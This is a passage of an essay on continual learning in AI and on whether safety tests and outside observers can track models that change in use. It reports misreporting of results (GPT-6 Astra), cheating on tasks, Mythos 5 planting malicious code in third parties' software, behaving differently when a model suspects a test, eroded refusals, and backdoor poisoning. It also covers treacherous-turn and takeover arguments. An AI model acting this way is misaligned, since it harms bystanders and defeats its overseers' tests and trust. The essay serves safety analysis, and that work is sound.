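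There has been progress on remedies that take less computing. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced much of the forgetting to the weights that help decide how likely each token is to come next, especially those for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. The remedy changes one setting in Adam, a common training algorithm, so that it adjusts weights less when they receive only faint signals. In tests on models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights, the change removed 39.4 to 67.9 percent of the forgetting in all seven configurations that trained stably. Combined with replay, it removed 79.8 percent in a test with a Qwen model and Korean text.

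That is a large gain for a very simple change, but used alone the change leaves at least a third of the forgetting, which would recur every day in a model that learned daily. The leading commercial models also have far more than 12 billion weights. Repairing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5 percent of the loss, so a developer who noticed the damage late would have to go back to an earlier version.

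Even when a fact survives, the model may not be able to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments that wrote invented facts into Qwen3 models and tracked them through 20 to 100 further additions. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact learned to recite it, but scored 27.4 points lower on questions that required using it. The gap fell to 5.4 points when the training data stated the fact in many different ways. A firm's records seldom do this, so a person or another model would have to rewrite them before training.

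### Slow results and separate copies

Quick feedback like Cursor's will become rarer even in programming. As agents take on longer tasks, users may return only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect users' feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because they will be judging finished work. Feedback could become drastically rarer in other jobs. A worker gets about 2,000 results in a working year if each task takes an hour, but four if each project takes three months.

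A long task also makes it hard to tell which step caused the outcome. Cursor gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message and carries on. Among hundreds of correct calls, this mistake barely changes the final score, so the training hardly discourages it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the tools available, and then adjusted the weights towards what the model would have done with the hint. That helps when something marks the mistake, but a negotiator who reveals too much in the second week gets no error message, and the deal may fail two months later for several reasons at once.

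Separate learning for each customer may cost less than Patel feared. His calculation for the Dwarkesh Podcast assumes that a firm's knowledge requires changes to all the weights, which may not be true. Developers can leave the main weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights for each customer, known as a low-rank adapter, so that customers still share most of the computing. It is unclear how much of an experienced employee's knowledge would fit in an adapter.

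Firms also have to trust a product that keeps changing. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists issues they would need to settle first, including privacy, deliberate data poisoning and how to return to an earlier version. It guesses that learning in the weights will first take hold in busy, valuable work with clear feedback. Cursor fits that description closely. If the guess is right, deployment will speed up learning most in jobs where laboratories can already train models fairly well without it.

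### How far continual learning had come by late 2026

Three new tests of learning from experience appeared between June and November 2026. All three used agents with frozen weights, which could learn only through notes, files and context.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared each system with a version of itself that started every problem afresh. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers this needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

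Asawa and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each system achieved. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its context and no special memory tools, gained 25.4 percent. The dedicated memory systems did no better, and one called ACE gained 8.6 percent at twice the cost. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite evidence against it. In a task about interpreting medical studies, the best system learned almost nothing, although experts had confirmed that there was something to learn.

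*Continual Learning Exam*, which appeared in October, tests AI agents on 120 sequences of five assignments written by more than 50 professionals. Later assignments rely on earlier findings. In one sequence, a chip engineer identifies relevant bug fixes, diagnoses a fault, adapts a repair, checks security and writes a notice for customers. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the sequences. Letting agents see feedback after a failure and try once more raised the typical completion rate by 5.3 points.

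These low scores are weaker evidence about learning than they seem, because they also depend on whether an agent can do difficult work at all. To pass an assignment, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, and if it fails one assignment, it also fails every later one in the sequence. Some of the 5.3 points may also come just from having a second attempt.

The most informative result on speed is from November. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, normally with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from problem to problem, and another started afresh each time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline they led by 1.2 points, and only two of the five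 were still ahead.

Experience therefore made the agents faster without reliably making their final answers better. Averaged over the whole period, the advantage ranged from 21.3 points for Kimi K3 to 3.0 for GPT-5.4. Qin and colleagues conclude that keeping knowledge and using it well are separate abilities. There is some evidence against levelling off, though. On the artificial problems, where the researchers knew what the tasks had in common, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on every later problem than on the first. Short tasks may also understate the value of experience, because a fresh agent can rediscover in 30 minutes what an experienced one remembers, but couldn't do the same with ten years of knowledge about a factory.

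Newer models may do better. Ou's board-game result, which covers models not included in these three tests, suggests that learning within a context was improving quickly at the end of the year.

Most of this evidence is about a in the toy model, and it suggests that a was small in 2026. Agents gained a little from experience, mostly early on, and Cursor needed billions of tokens for gains of a few percent. With a at 0.1, b would have to exceed 10 for growth to accelerate, and no market can expand that fast for long. Levelling off therefore looks more likely than acceleration, as long as the methods stay as they are. A better learning method could change this abruptly. With b at 3, raising a from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise p from 0.6 to 1.5 and cut warning time from 9.5 units to 0.43, which no one could predict from measurements taken before the change.

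### What researchers expected

In 2026 the organisers of an essay series on continual learning surveyed AI safety researchers about the topic. Ten replied, and one asked that their answers stay private. The other nine were Nikola Jurkovic of METR, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, two doctoral students at the University of Toronto, a research fellow and four people who remained anonymous. The organisers called the survey fairly low-effort, and not everyone answered every question.

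The survey defined a continual learner as an agent that keeps changing during deployment, learns new abilities efficiently from those changes and doesn't catastrophically forget old ones. It asked respondents how far they agreed with the essays' arguments, how much various risks worried them, what they forecast and which lines of research looked promising. Respondents all answered on the same side of the midpoint for only three of the 18 questions with numerical answers. They all found the definition at least tolerable, thought continual learning would give attackers more ways to corrupt a model through training, and wanted more research to clear up confusion about the subject.

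On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50 percent, and three of those put it below 30. One respondent who said 40 percent would have said 65 for prototypes that worked but were too expensive, unreliable or insecure for wide use. Another expected a wait of 10 to 15 years.

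The organisers defined transformative AI as AI that can do, on its own, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Four of six respondents put the chance that the first such AI would be a continual learner above 50 percent, and three of them put it above 70 percent. So several respondents thought continual learning would probably matter a great deal, but probably not within three years.

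Nine people, most of them from one research community, cannot settle when a technology will arrive, but the spread of their forecasts is still informative because well-known practitioners disagreed almost as much. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to work through the weaknesses of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning. Two months later, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. In February 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that saved skills and longer contexts would be good enough, and that this would be clear within the year.

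One respondent said continual learning might make gains in ability depend on broad deployment, which would change the politics of AI development. Another thought continual learning could be much closer than the organisers imagined, because the copies of their models that AI companies use internally may already share much of what they learn through common code and files of saved skills.

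## Would outsiders see dangerous abilities coming?

If copies of a model working inside an AI company already share much of what they learn, outsiders have no direct way to find out. Governments, independent testers, journalists and voters depend on indirect signs, some of which appear years after the ability itself.

Suppose that in January a laboratory finishes training a model that can do the whole job of an insurance claims handler. Its own staff find out within weeks. The laboratory releases the model in May, and benchmark scores come out the same day. Over the summer a few researchers try it on real claims. Insurers run pilots in the autumn, and the first of them cuts staff the following spring. The unemployment rate doesn't move until dozens of firms follow, perhaps a year later. Someone who watched only that rate would learn of the ability more than two years after the laboratory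 did. An ability to break into computer networks might never affect the unemployment rate, because the model's owner needs no customers to use it.

### Jobs and layoffs

The American labour market showed little sign of powerful AI in late 2026. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026), although hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

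Companies' own explanations for layoffs are poor evidence, though. A firm with falling sales may blame AI because it sounds better, and a firm that has replaced people with AI may keep quiet about it. The layoff count also leaves out people a firm decided not to hire. Many employers would probably use a capable AI to avoid hiring before they used it to replace staff, since leaving a post empty is cheaper and less unpleasant than dismissing somebody.

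Building AI also creates jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs it counted. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that the data-centre boom and the accompanying rise in share prices have together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Without them, the November rate might have been about 4.3 percent. AI could therefore already have displaced a fair number of workers without raising the unemployment rate.

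In the summer, economists at the US Federal Reserve likewise reported small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing fast. If so, labour statistics mostly reflect how far AI has spread and are a poor guide to what it can do.

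### Output

Output figures such as gross domestic product (GDP) have the same weakness. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. The extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom, because companies import most of the equipment. If a company buys a $10,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10,000, so GDP doesn't change.

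This estimate covers only the effect of building AI, because Furman left out any productivity gain from using it. He believes a small gain is starting to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect on productivity and think the recent pickup probably has older causes.

Kokotajlo has argued since 2020 that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He says the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a disaster, and that it could come before growth changes at all. He was responding to Christiano and others, who had defined the speed of takeoff by how quickly the world economy doubles. There is some precedent for such a shift in power. In the 1520s and 1530s, small Spanish forces with many local allies overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, with no surge in world output beforehand.

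AI could produce the same sequence if a laboratory used its best systems for its own research instead of selling them. American GDP is about $34 trillion by Furman's figures, so if that research added $50 billion, GDP would rise by 0.15 percent, which could easily be lost in ordinary revisions to the statistics. Military systems, or systems specialised in political persuasion, could shift power with even less effect on output.

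One advantage of GDP over most other signs is that AI companies don't compile it. A jump in growth to several times its usual rate would be strong evidence that AI was doing a large share of the world's work. But Kokotajlo's argument implies that ordinary growth is only weak evidence of safety.

A reader of Kokotajlo's argument suggested judging a takeoff by whether people could foresee it. Under this test, nobody should create an AI with a transformative ability while most influential people think it very unlikely that anyone will do so within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea. Mathematics came close to failing the test in 2026. OpenAI had expected AI to make only very small discoveries that year, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November.

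### Benchmarks and trials on real work

Test scores appear much sooner than economic effects, but they are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark came out, but the economy hardly changed. Epoch AI's explanation is that benchmarks have to be quick to run and easy to grade, which limits them to tidy tasks with clear endings.

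Epoch AI therefore began trying models on its own staff's work. In February the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but many of the site's predictions were far from the original model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after giving it about forty comments, Ho still felt he would do better to start from scratch. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into the publishing system but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of doing each task to his satisfaction by the end of 2026. He expected the chance to reach 50 percent between late 2027 and early 2029.

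In the larger October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded the work of six models by the standards they would apply to an employee. Only a score of 100 percent would justify handing a task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

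In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

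A model that scores 82 percent without automating any tasks may be closer to automation than it sounds. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each of them 65 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in about 1 percent of attempts. If it meets each requirement 82 percent of the time, that rises to 14 percent of attempts, and at 95 percent it rises to 60 percent. As the score rose steadily, the model would produce almost no usable work for a long time and then a great deal of it quickly. But real requirements aren't independent. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning their points on the easier ones, in which case the hard ones could remain unmet for years.

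Epoch AI has already partly automated the making of basic charts. It removed this task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. That is sensible, but if a trial drops each task once AI masters it, its results can keep showing that AI has mastered none of its tasks.

These results suggest that the economic figures are flat for two reasons. In work like Epoch AI's, the effect of AI is still weak, because an employer saves little if somebody has to check and repair everything the model produces. In programming and mathematics, the figures seem to lag, since AI already does a lot of expert work there but little of it shows up in employment or GDP. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the unemployment rate.

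### Rising tides and crashing waves

How much warning outsiders get from trials on real work depends on whether abilities arrive gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, is the largest study of this question and disputes METR's picture of rapid surges. It uses "crashing waves" for progress in which models quickly go from almost always failing at a kind of task to almost always succeeding, and "rising tides" for gradual improvement on tasks of every length.

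Mertens and colleagues started from the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. They then gathered 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks, gave each example to five of 41 models, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 that it matches an average worker's, and a 9 that it is better. They collected more than 60,000 ratings.

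Across all models, 60 percent of answers earned at least a 7 and 27 percent earned a 9. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8 percent. The main finding is that success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. By the study's estimates, a model that succeeds on 60 percent of one-hour tasks would still succeed on about 47 percent of hundred-hour tasks. With the much steeper slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, the figure would be about 15 percent.

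The slope determines how abrupt progress is. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 2.7 months (the study's estimate), success at tasks of a given length would rise from 10 to 90 percent in about three years on the steep slope and about twelve years on the shallow one.

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60 to 70 percent. If that pace holds, they will produce usable answers to 88 to 97 percent of the tasks by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. They conclude that governments probably have several years to adapt.

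These tasks were much tidier than real jobs. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or dealing with anyone. This probably explains much of the contrast with Epoch AI's results, where no output was good enough.

A shallow slope is also less reassuring for individual workers than it first appears. It means that a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, but AI could still learn each task suddenly. If AI mastered a different one of ten equally long tasks overnight each year, the average success rate would rise steadily by ten points a year, while every affected worker would experience a sudden change. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same tasks through many generations of models.

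Mertens and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from METR's mainly because the two studies tested different kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers, such as finding a subtle bug, while many of theirs depend on judgement. If that is right, both studies can be correct, which would be bad for warning time, because breaking into a computer system is much more like METR's tasks than like writing a letter for a social worker. The public could see AI improve gradually at ordinary work while more dangerous skills arrived suddenly.

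Some late-2026 results show abrupt gains. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, have risen quickly this year. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent, about double the score of the next-best model, Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty in six months.

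### Internal use before public release

All of these signs depend on someone outside the laboratory having the model. Anthropic began using Mythos internally in February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. In April it gave a preview to selected organisations, and the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model, so a few outsiders learned what it could do about two months before everyone else. Before the preview, independent testers could not run their benchmarks on it, and outsiders could learn about it only from the company's statements, leaks, or an accident too large to keep quiet. Most insurers and freelance clients could not try the model before June, so its effects on their work could hardly have shown up in output and employment.

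Four months is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law, but how much AI can improve in that time depends on the pace of progress. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, a four-month gap covers about as much progress as eight months once did. At eight times the earlier pace, a laboratory that cut the gap to one month would still make that much progress within it.

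Patel predicts that laboratories will release models earlier to learn from users, which would shrink the gap. The prediction has some technical support. Cursor's engineers found that a model learns best from data that its current version produced, so a laboratory that kept its best model private could not train it as well on customers' use of a weaker one.

Companies would feel the least pressure to release models in order to improve their programming and AI research, the abilities for which outsiders most need warning, because models can learn these from the company's own staff. Chips that serve customers are also unavailable for experiments, so if automated research were going well, a company might decide to use its limited supply for that instead. Release dates also depend on things other than the need to learn. OpenAI, for instance, limited the release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026.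 A company could compromise by offering its strongest model to a few chosen firms under secrecy agreements, which would bring in useful experience but reveal almost nothing to the public.

Earlier release would probably give outsiders a better view of AI abilities in sales, law or logistics. For AI research and hacking, requiring companies to report on models they use internally would show outsiders more than commercial pressure would.

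### Separate copies in many firms

If the pressure works, laboratories will send models out to thousands of firms as soon as training ends. Outsiders would then face a different problem. At present, an independent tester can buy access to Claude Fable 5.2 for an afternoon and examine much the same model that a bank is using, because customers share the same frozen weights.

Once models learn on the job, a bank's copy may have spent a year handling fraud cases, and an outside tester's copy will know nothing about them. The tester could ask to examine the bank's copy, but that copy may have absorbed customer records and trade secrets, so the bank would have good reasons to refuse, some of them legal. The tester also wouldn't know when to ask. Outside scrutiny is now concentrated around the day a company announces a new model, but Dwarkesh Podcast points out that if the weights change every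 day, the moment between training and deployment "will not be a meaningfully distinct category", and a test result could be out of date within a week.

Checking a small sample of copies would probably miss a dangerous skill that only a few of them have. Suppose 500 firms each have their own version, and five of them have picked up such a skill. An inspector who examined 20 versions at random would have an 81 percent chance of missing all five. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to examine 225, nearly half of the total.

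The developer is in a far better position to spot dangerous abilities. If the copies run on its computers, it could check all of them at once for unusual changes, especially if it merges their lessons into a central model. Governments could require it to do this and share the results. Outsiders would then depend on a company to report bad news about its main product, but this would still be much better than sampling.

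Reed is confident that deployment makes progress visible because of a different group of observers, the people who work alongside the systems. Thousands of employees would see what the copies did every day, and some would talk, which is an advantage over a model that never leaves a data centre. However, each employee would see only a fragment, such as a purchasing system that had become better at dealing with suppliers, and would have no particular reason to find it alarming.

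### Must weak systems fail before strong ones succeed?

An accident or an act of sabotage can show that an AI system will cause harm when it gets the chance, which economic figures don't show. People on AI safety forums have long argued about whether to expect such incidents early enough to serve as warnings.

Optimists argue that if AI improves step by step, systems able to attempt something harmful will exist before systems able to get away with it. They expect some of the early systems to try to deceive their developers, copy themselves or steal money, and to fail. People will notice and fix the fault before a more capable system can exploit it. On this view, a catastrophe without any warning shot would require a large jump in ability, which slow progress makes unlikely.

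One objection is that a system clever enough to plan a takeover may also be clever enough to see that the attempt would fail, and so behave well until it is stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Optimists answer that such a system would have to judge very accurately both its chances and how closely people are watching. They argue that early systems would sometimes misjudge these, and that with enough systems somebody would catch one.

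That answer depends on the systems being different from each other. If 100 unrelated systems each have a 5 percent chance of acting too soon, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. If all 100 are copies of a single model and judge the situation in the same way, the chance is only 5 percent. With four distinct models, roughly Patel's count of prominent AI minds, it is about 19 percent. Sceptics therefore reply that similar AIs could all cooperate while that was the better choice for them, then all stop at about the same point, without an incompetent one acting early and exposing the rest.

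The assumption that copies of one model judge identically is too strong, because they behave differently in different circumstances. A copy that has misread its instructions might act when the others would wait. Similarity also helps testers find faults that the copies don't hide, since a fault in one is probably present in all. For example, according to the Center for AI Safety, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR discovered this using only its own access to the model. It was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting misbehaviour at the time, but warned that future models might get better at concealing it.

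Learning on the job could make an early failure more or less likely. If each firm's copy learns separately, the systems will become more varied, and one of them is more likely to do something rash and conspicuous. If the developer merges their lessons every night, the systems will stay alike, so inspecting one will reveal more about all of them, but they are also more likely to go wrong at the same time.

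## Can safety tests keep up with a model that learns in use?

Testing one copy of a model provides some information about the others only while all of them stay as they were when tested. Current safety testing depends on the copies staying the same. A developer gives the frozen model to testers, who may work for the company or for a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testers ask it for help with malware or biological weapons and report what they find. The developer then releases the same weights, so the findings apply to what customers get until the next version comes out.

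A model card is the document that developers publish with a new model. Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that nobody can assume the card is still accurate if the model keeps changing after release, and that the tests behind it cost too much to repeat constantly. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to behave well is also a large and expensive part of training, so developers can't redo it every day.

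The assumption was never entirely true. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how customers raise a model's abilities after release by giving it better tools, more computing time or confidential data. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover an unknown software vulnerability. Testing the language model alone could have missed that ability. Testers can try to anticipate these additions because the underlying model stays the same, but if the model itself learns, they would have to anticipate what it will experience.

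### CodeBot after six months

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, that does well in its safety tests. It refuses to write malware, offers only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

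Over six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at attacking software, though nobody intended this.

The model's refusals also weaken. When it declines a request for code, users sometimes object that they are security professionals who need it to test their own systems. Most are telling the truth or are merely annoyed. A model that learns from user satisfaction will find that objections usually come from honest people, and after thousands of such exchanges it will give in more easily to everyone.

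CodeBot may also learn to recognise tests, because testers tend to write formally and probe systematically. If it becomes more cautious in response to that style, the tests will measure only how it behaves when tested.

A model that learns in use seems likely to start refusing less before it becomes much more capable. Cursor's updates from real use have so far brought only small gains in ability. Weakening refusals is a much smaller change, because it takes only a score that rewards pleasing the user, and Cursor's scoring already draws on users' reactions.

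### What further training does to safety behaviour

Developers and their customers already fine-tune finished models, training them further on their own data. Chan calls this a weak form of continual learning, and researchers have measured its effect on safety.

For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much smaller Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models a set of harmful requests before and after the training. With Alpaca, the share that GPT-3.5 Turbo fully obeyed rose from under 6 percent to about 32 percent, and the share for Llama-2 rose from almost nothing to about 16 percent. Safety weakened more for some kinds of harm than for others, so a quick check on one kind could miss the damage.

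Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, found the same effect with narrower material. They trained Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights on school mathematics, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, and on code. Each kind of training made it easier to get harmful answers from the models, and adding some harmful examples made it easier still. They treat the loss of safety as a case of catastrophic forgetting, which fits the Oxford researchers' observation that learning something else changes the same weights that encode a model's safety training.

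Removing harmful material from the training data therefore doesn't solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that an attacker could deliberately use innocuous data to get past a company that screens customers' training files for explicitly harmful examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the weakening of safety as a structural property of fine-tuning, since harmless text can still change the weights in damaging ways.

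*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the way CodeBot loses its refusals. A model was trained to answer harmless requests worded so that it had at first refused them. The experiment examined when this new willingness carried over to harmful requests.

An agent can become less safe during use even when its model's weights are frozen. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents became less safe merely by collecting notes on their past successes and failures. Some also began to exploit whatever earned good feedback, as a customer-service agent might offer unneeded refunds because earlier refunds led to high ratings. In that part of the study, the models produced no unsafe answers without stored memory. In one run, a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, since the agent's safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60, apparently because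 of a particular incident in its experience.

These experiments are only proxies for continual learning at scale. Most used small or old models and a single round of further training, and made no attempt to preserve the models' safety. A company that updated its model every day could include safety examples in each update and go back to an earlier version if something went wrong. Chan also notes that forgetting causes less trouble in large models, which have more room for new knowledge. However, none of these studies followed a leading model through months of learning from real users, some of them hostile. They show that safety behaviour can weaken without anyone intending it, but not how fast this would happen in a well-run service.

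### One user's input in everybody's model

Today, someone who tricks a chatbot into misbehaving usually affects only their own conversation. With pooled learning, that misbehavior could reach every customer at the next update. In the predictions from Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel worries that users could plant a backdoor in the shared model, a hidden instruction that makes it misbehave when it meets a certain trigger.

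An attacker may not need much data to make a model unsafe. Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Those ten examples were the entire training set, though. In a system that learns from all its users together, they would be mixed with millions of ordinary exchanges that reinforce normal behavior, and an attacker who wanted the model to be generally harmful would have to outweigh them. A backdoor is easier to plant if its trigger is a phrase that nobody else uses, because no other user's data would counteract it. A tester who doesn't know the phrase is also unlikely to type it.

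Patel compares the problem to raising children, who sometimes pick up terrible ideas in the world while their parents hope they taught them enough common sense. The comparison is reasonable for a single copy of a model, but it leaves out that copies pool what they learn, so a terrible idea picked up by one could quickly spread to the others.

A developer could limit the damage by storing what each customer's copy learns in a separate set of weights, so that a corrupted copy would harm only one customer. But the developer would give up the shared learning that makes the product valuable, and inspectors would again have thousands of different copies to check.

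### When a model suspects a test

Models have become good at recognising tests even without learning in use. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

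A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure how often this suspicion affects behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from its safety audit, and a judge scored how closely any suspicion of being tested was connected to the model's behavior. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that this connection was clear in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

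In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. When a line at the top of the task stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

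In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description pushed the results the other way. These findings may not conflict with peralice's, because peralice's extra line also revealed what the benchmark was for.

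In July, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulation and found that the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

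XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed they were being tested.

Passing a safety test is less reassuring if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 45 percent of them, and a model that passes has nearly a 6 percent chance of being dangerous. If all of them do, that chance is 10 percent, the same as before the test. A failure still means that a model is dangerous, so tests of such models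 keep more of their value as alarms than as reassurance.

Developers can compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI intends to keep tracking the gap between them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes monitoring models during training and internal use, and simulating deployment. These methods help with misbehaviour common enough to show up in ordinary work. They help less with rare, catastrophic acts, which are the main reason for testing in advance.

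### Proposals for testing a changing model

The Oxford researchers suggest drift limits, under which a developer has to test its model again once it has moved a certain distance from the version that passed. That distance is hard to choose. Developers can easily measure how far the weights have moved, but a model that learns Korean may move a long way without becoming dangerous, while a small shift might weaken its refusals. Measuring behaviour makes more sense, provided the comparison is with the version that passed the full tests, not just the previous update. Cursor checks each new version to make sure nothing has become significantly worse, and can release one every five hours, or about 1,750 a year. If each update removed a thousandth of a model's remaining refusals, it would look harmless compared with the one before, but after a year the model would refuse only about 17 percent of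 what it originally refused. No affordable test would detect a single step, which amounts to one extra bad answer in a set of 1,000 harmful requests.

Developers could also screen the training data before each update. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) starts from the idea that a safe model's weights lie in a "safe basin", a region that further training can push them out of. It scores each training example by how much it contributes to the loss of safety. If the scores are reliable, a developer could leave out the worst examples, including ones that look harmless to a reader. But the developer would have to screen billions of tokens several times a day.

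Update logs, which record what a model learned and when, would be most useful after an accident. If CodeBot helped someone break into a hospital's computers, investigators would want to know whether the cause was its original training or something users taught it. Logs and saved versions would let them find the week the behaviour changed. The logs would be much less useful as an early warning, because CodeBot's refusals weaken through thousands of individually ordinary exchanges, and a person reading the log wouldn't find a bad entry. The logs would also contain customers' private work.

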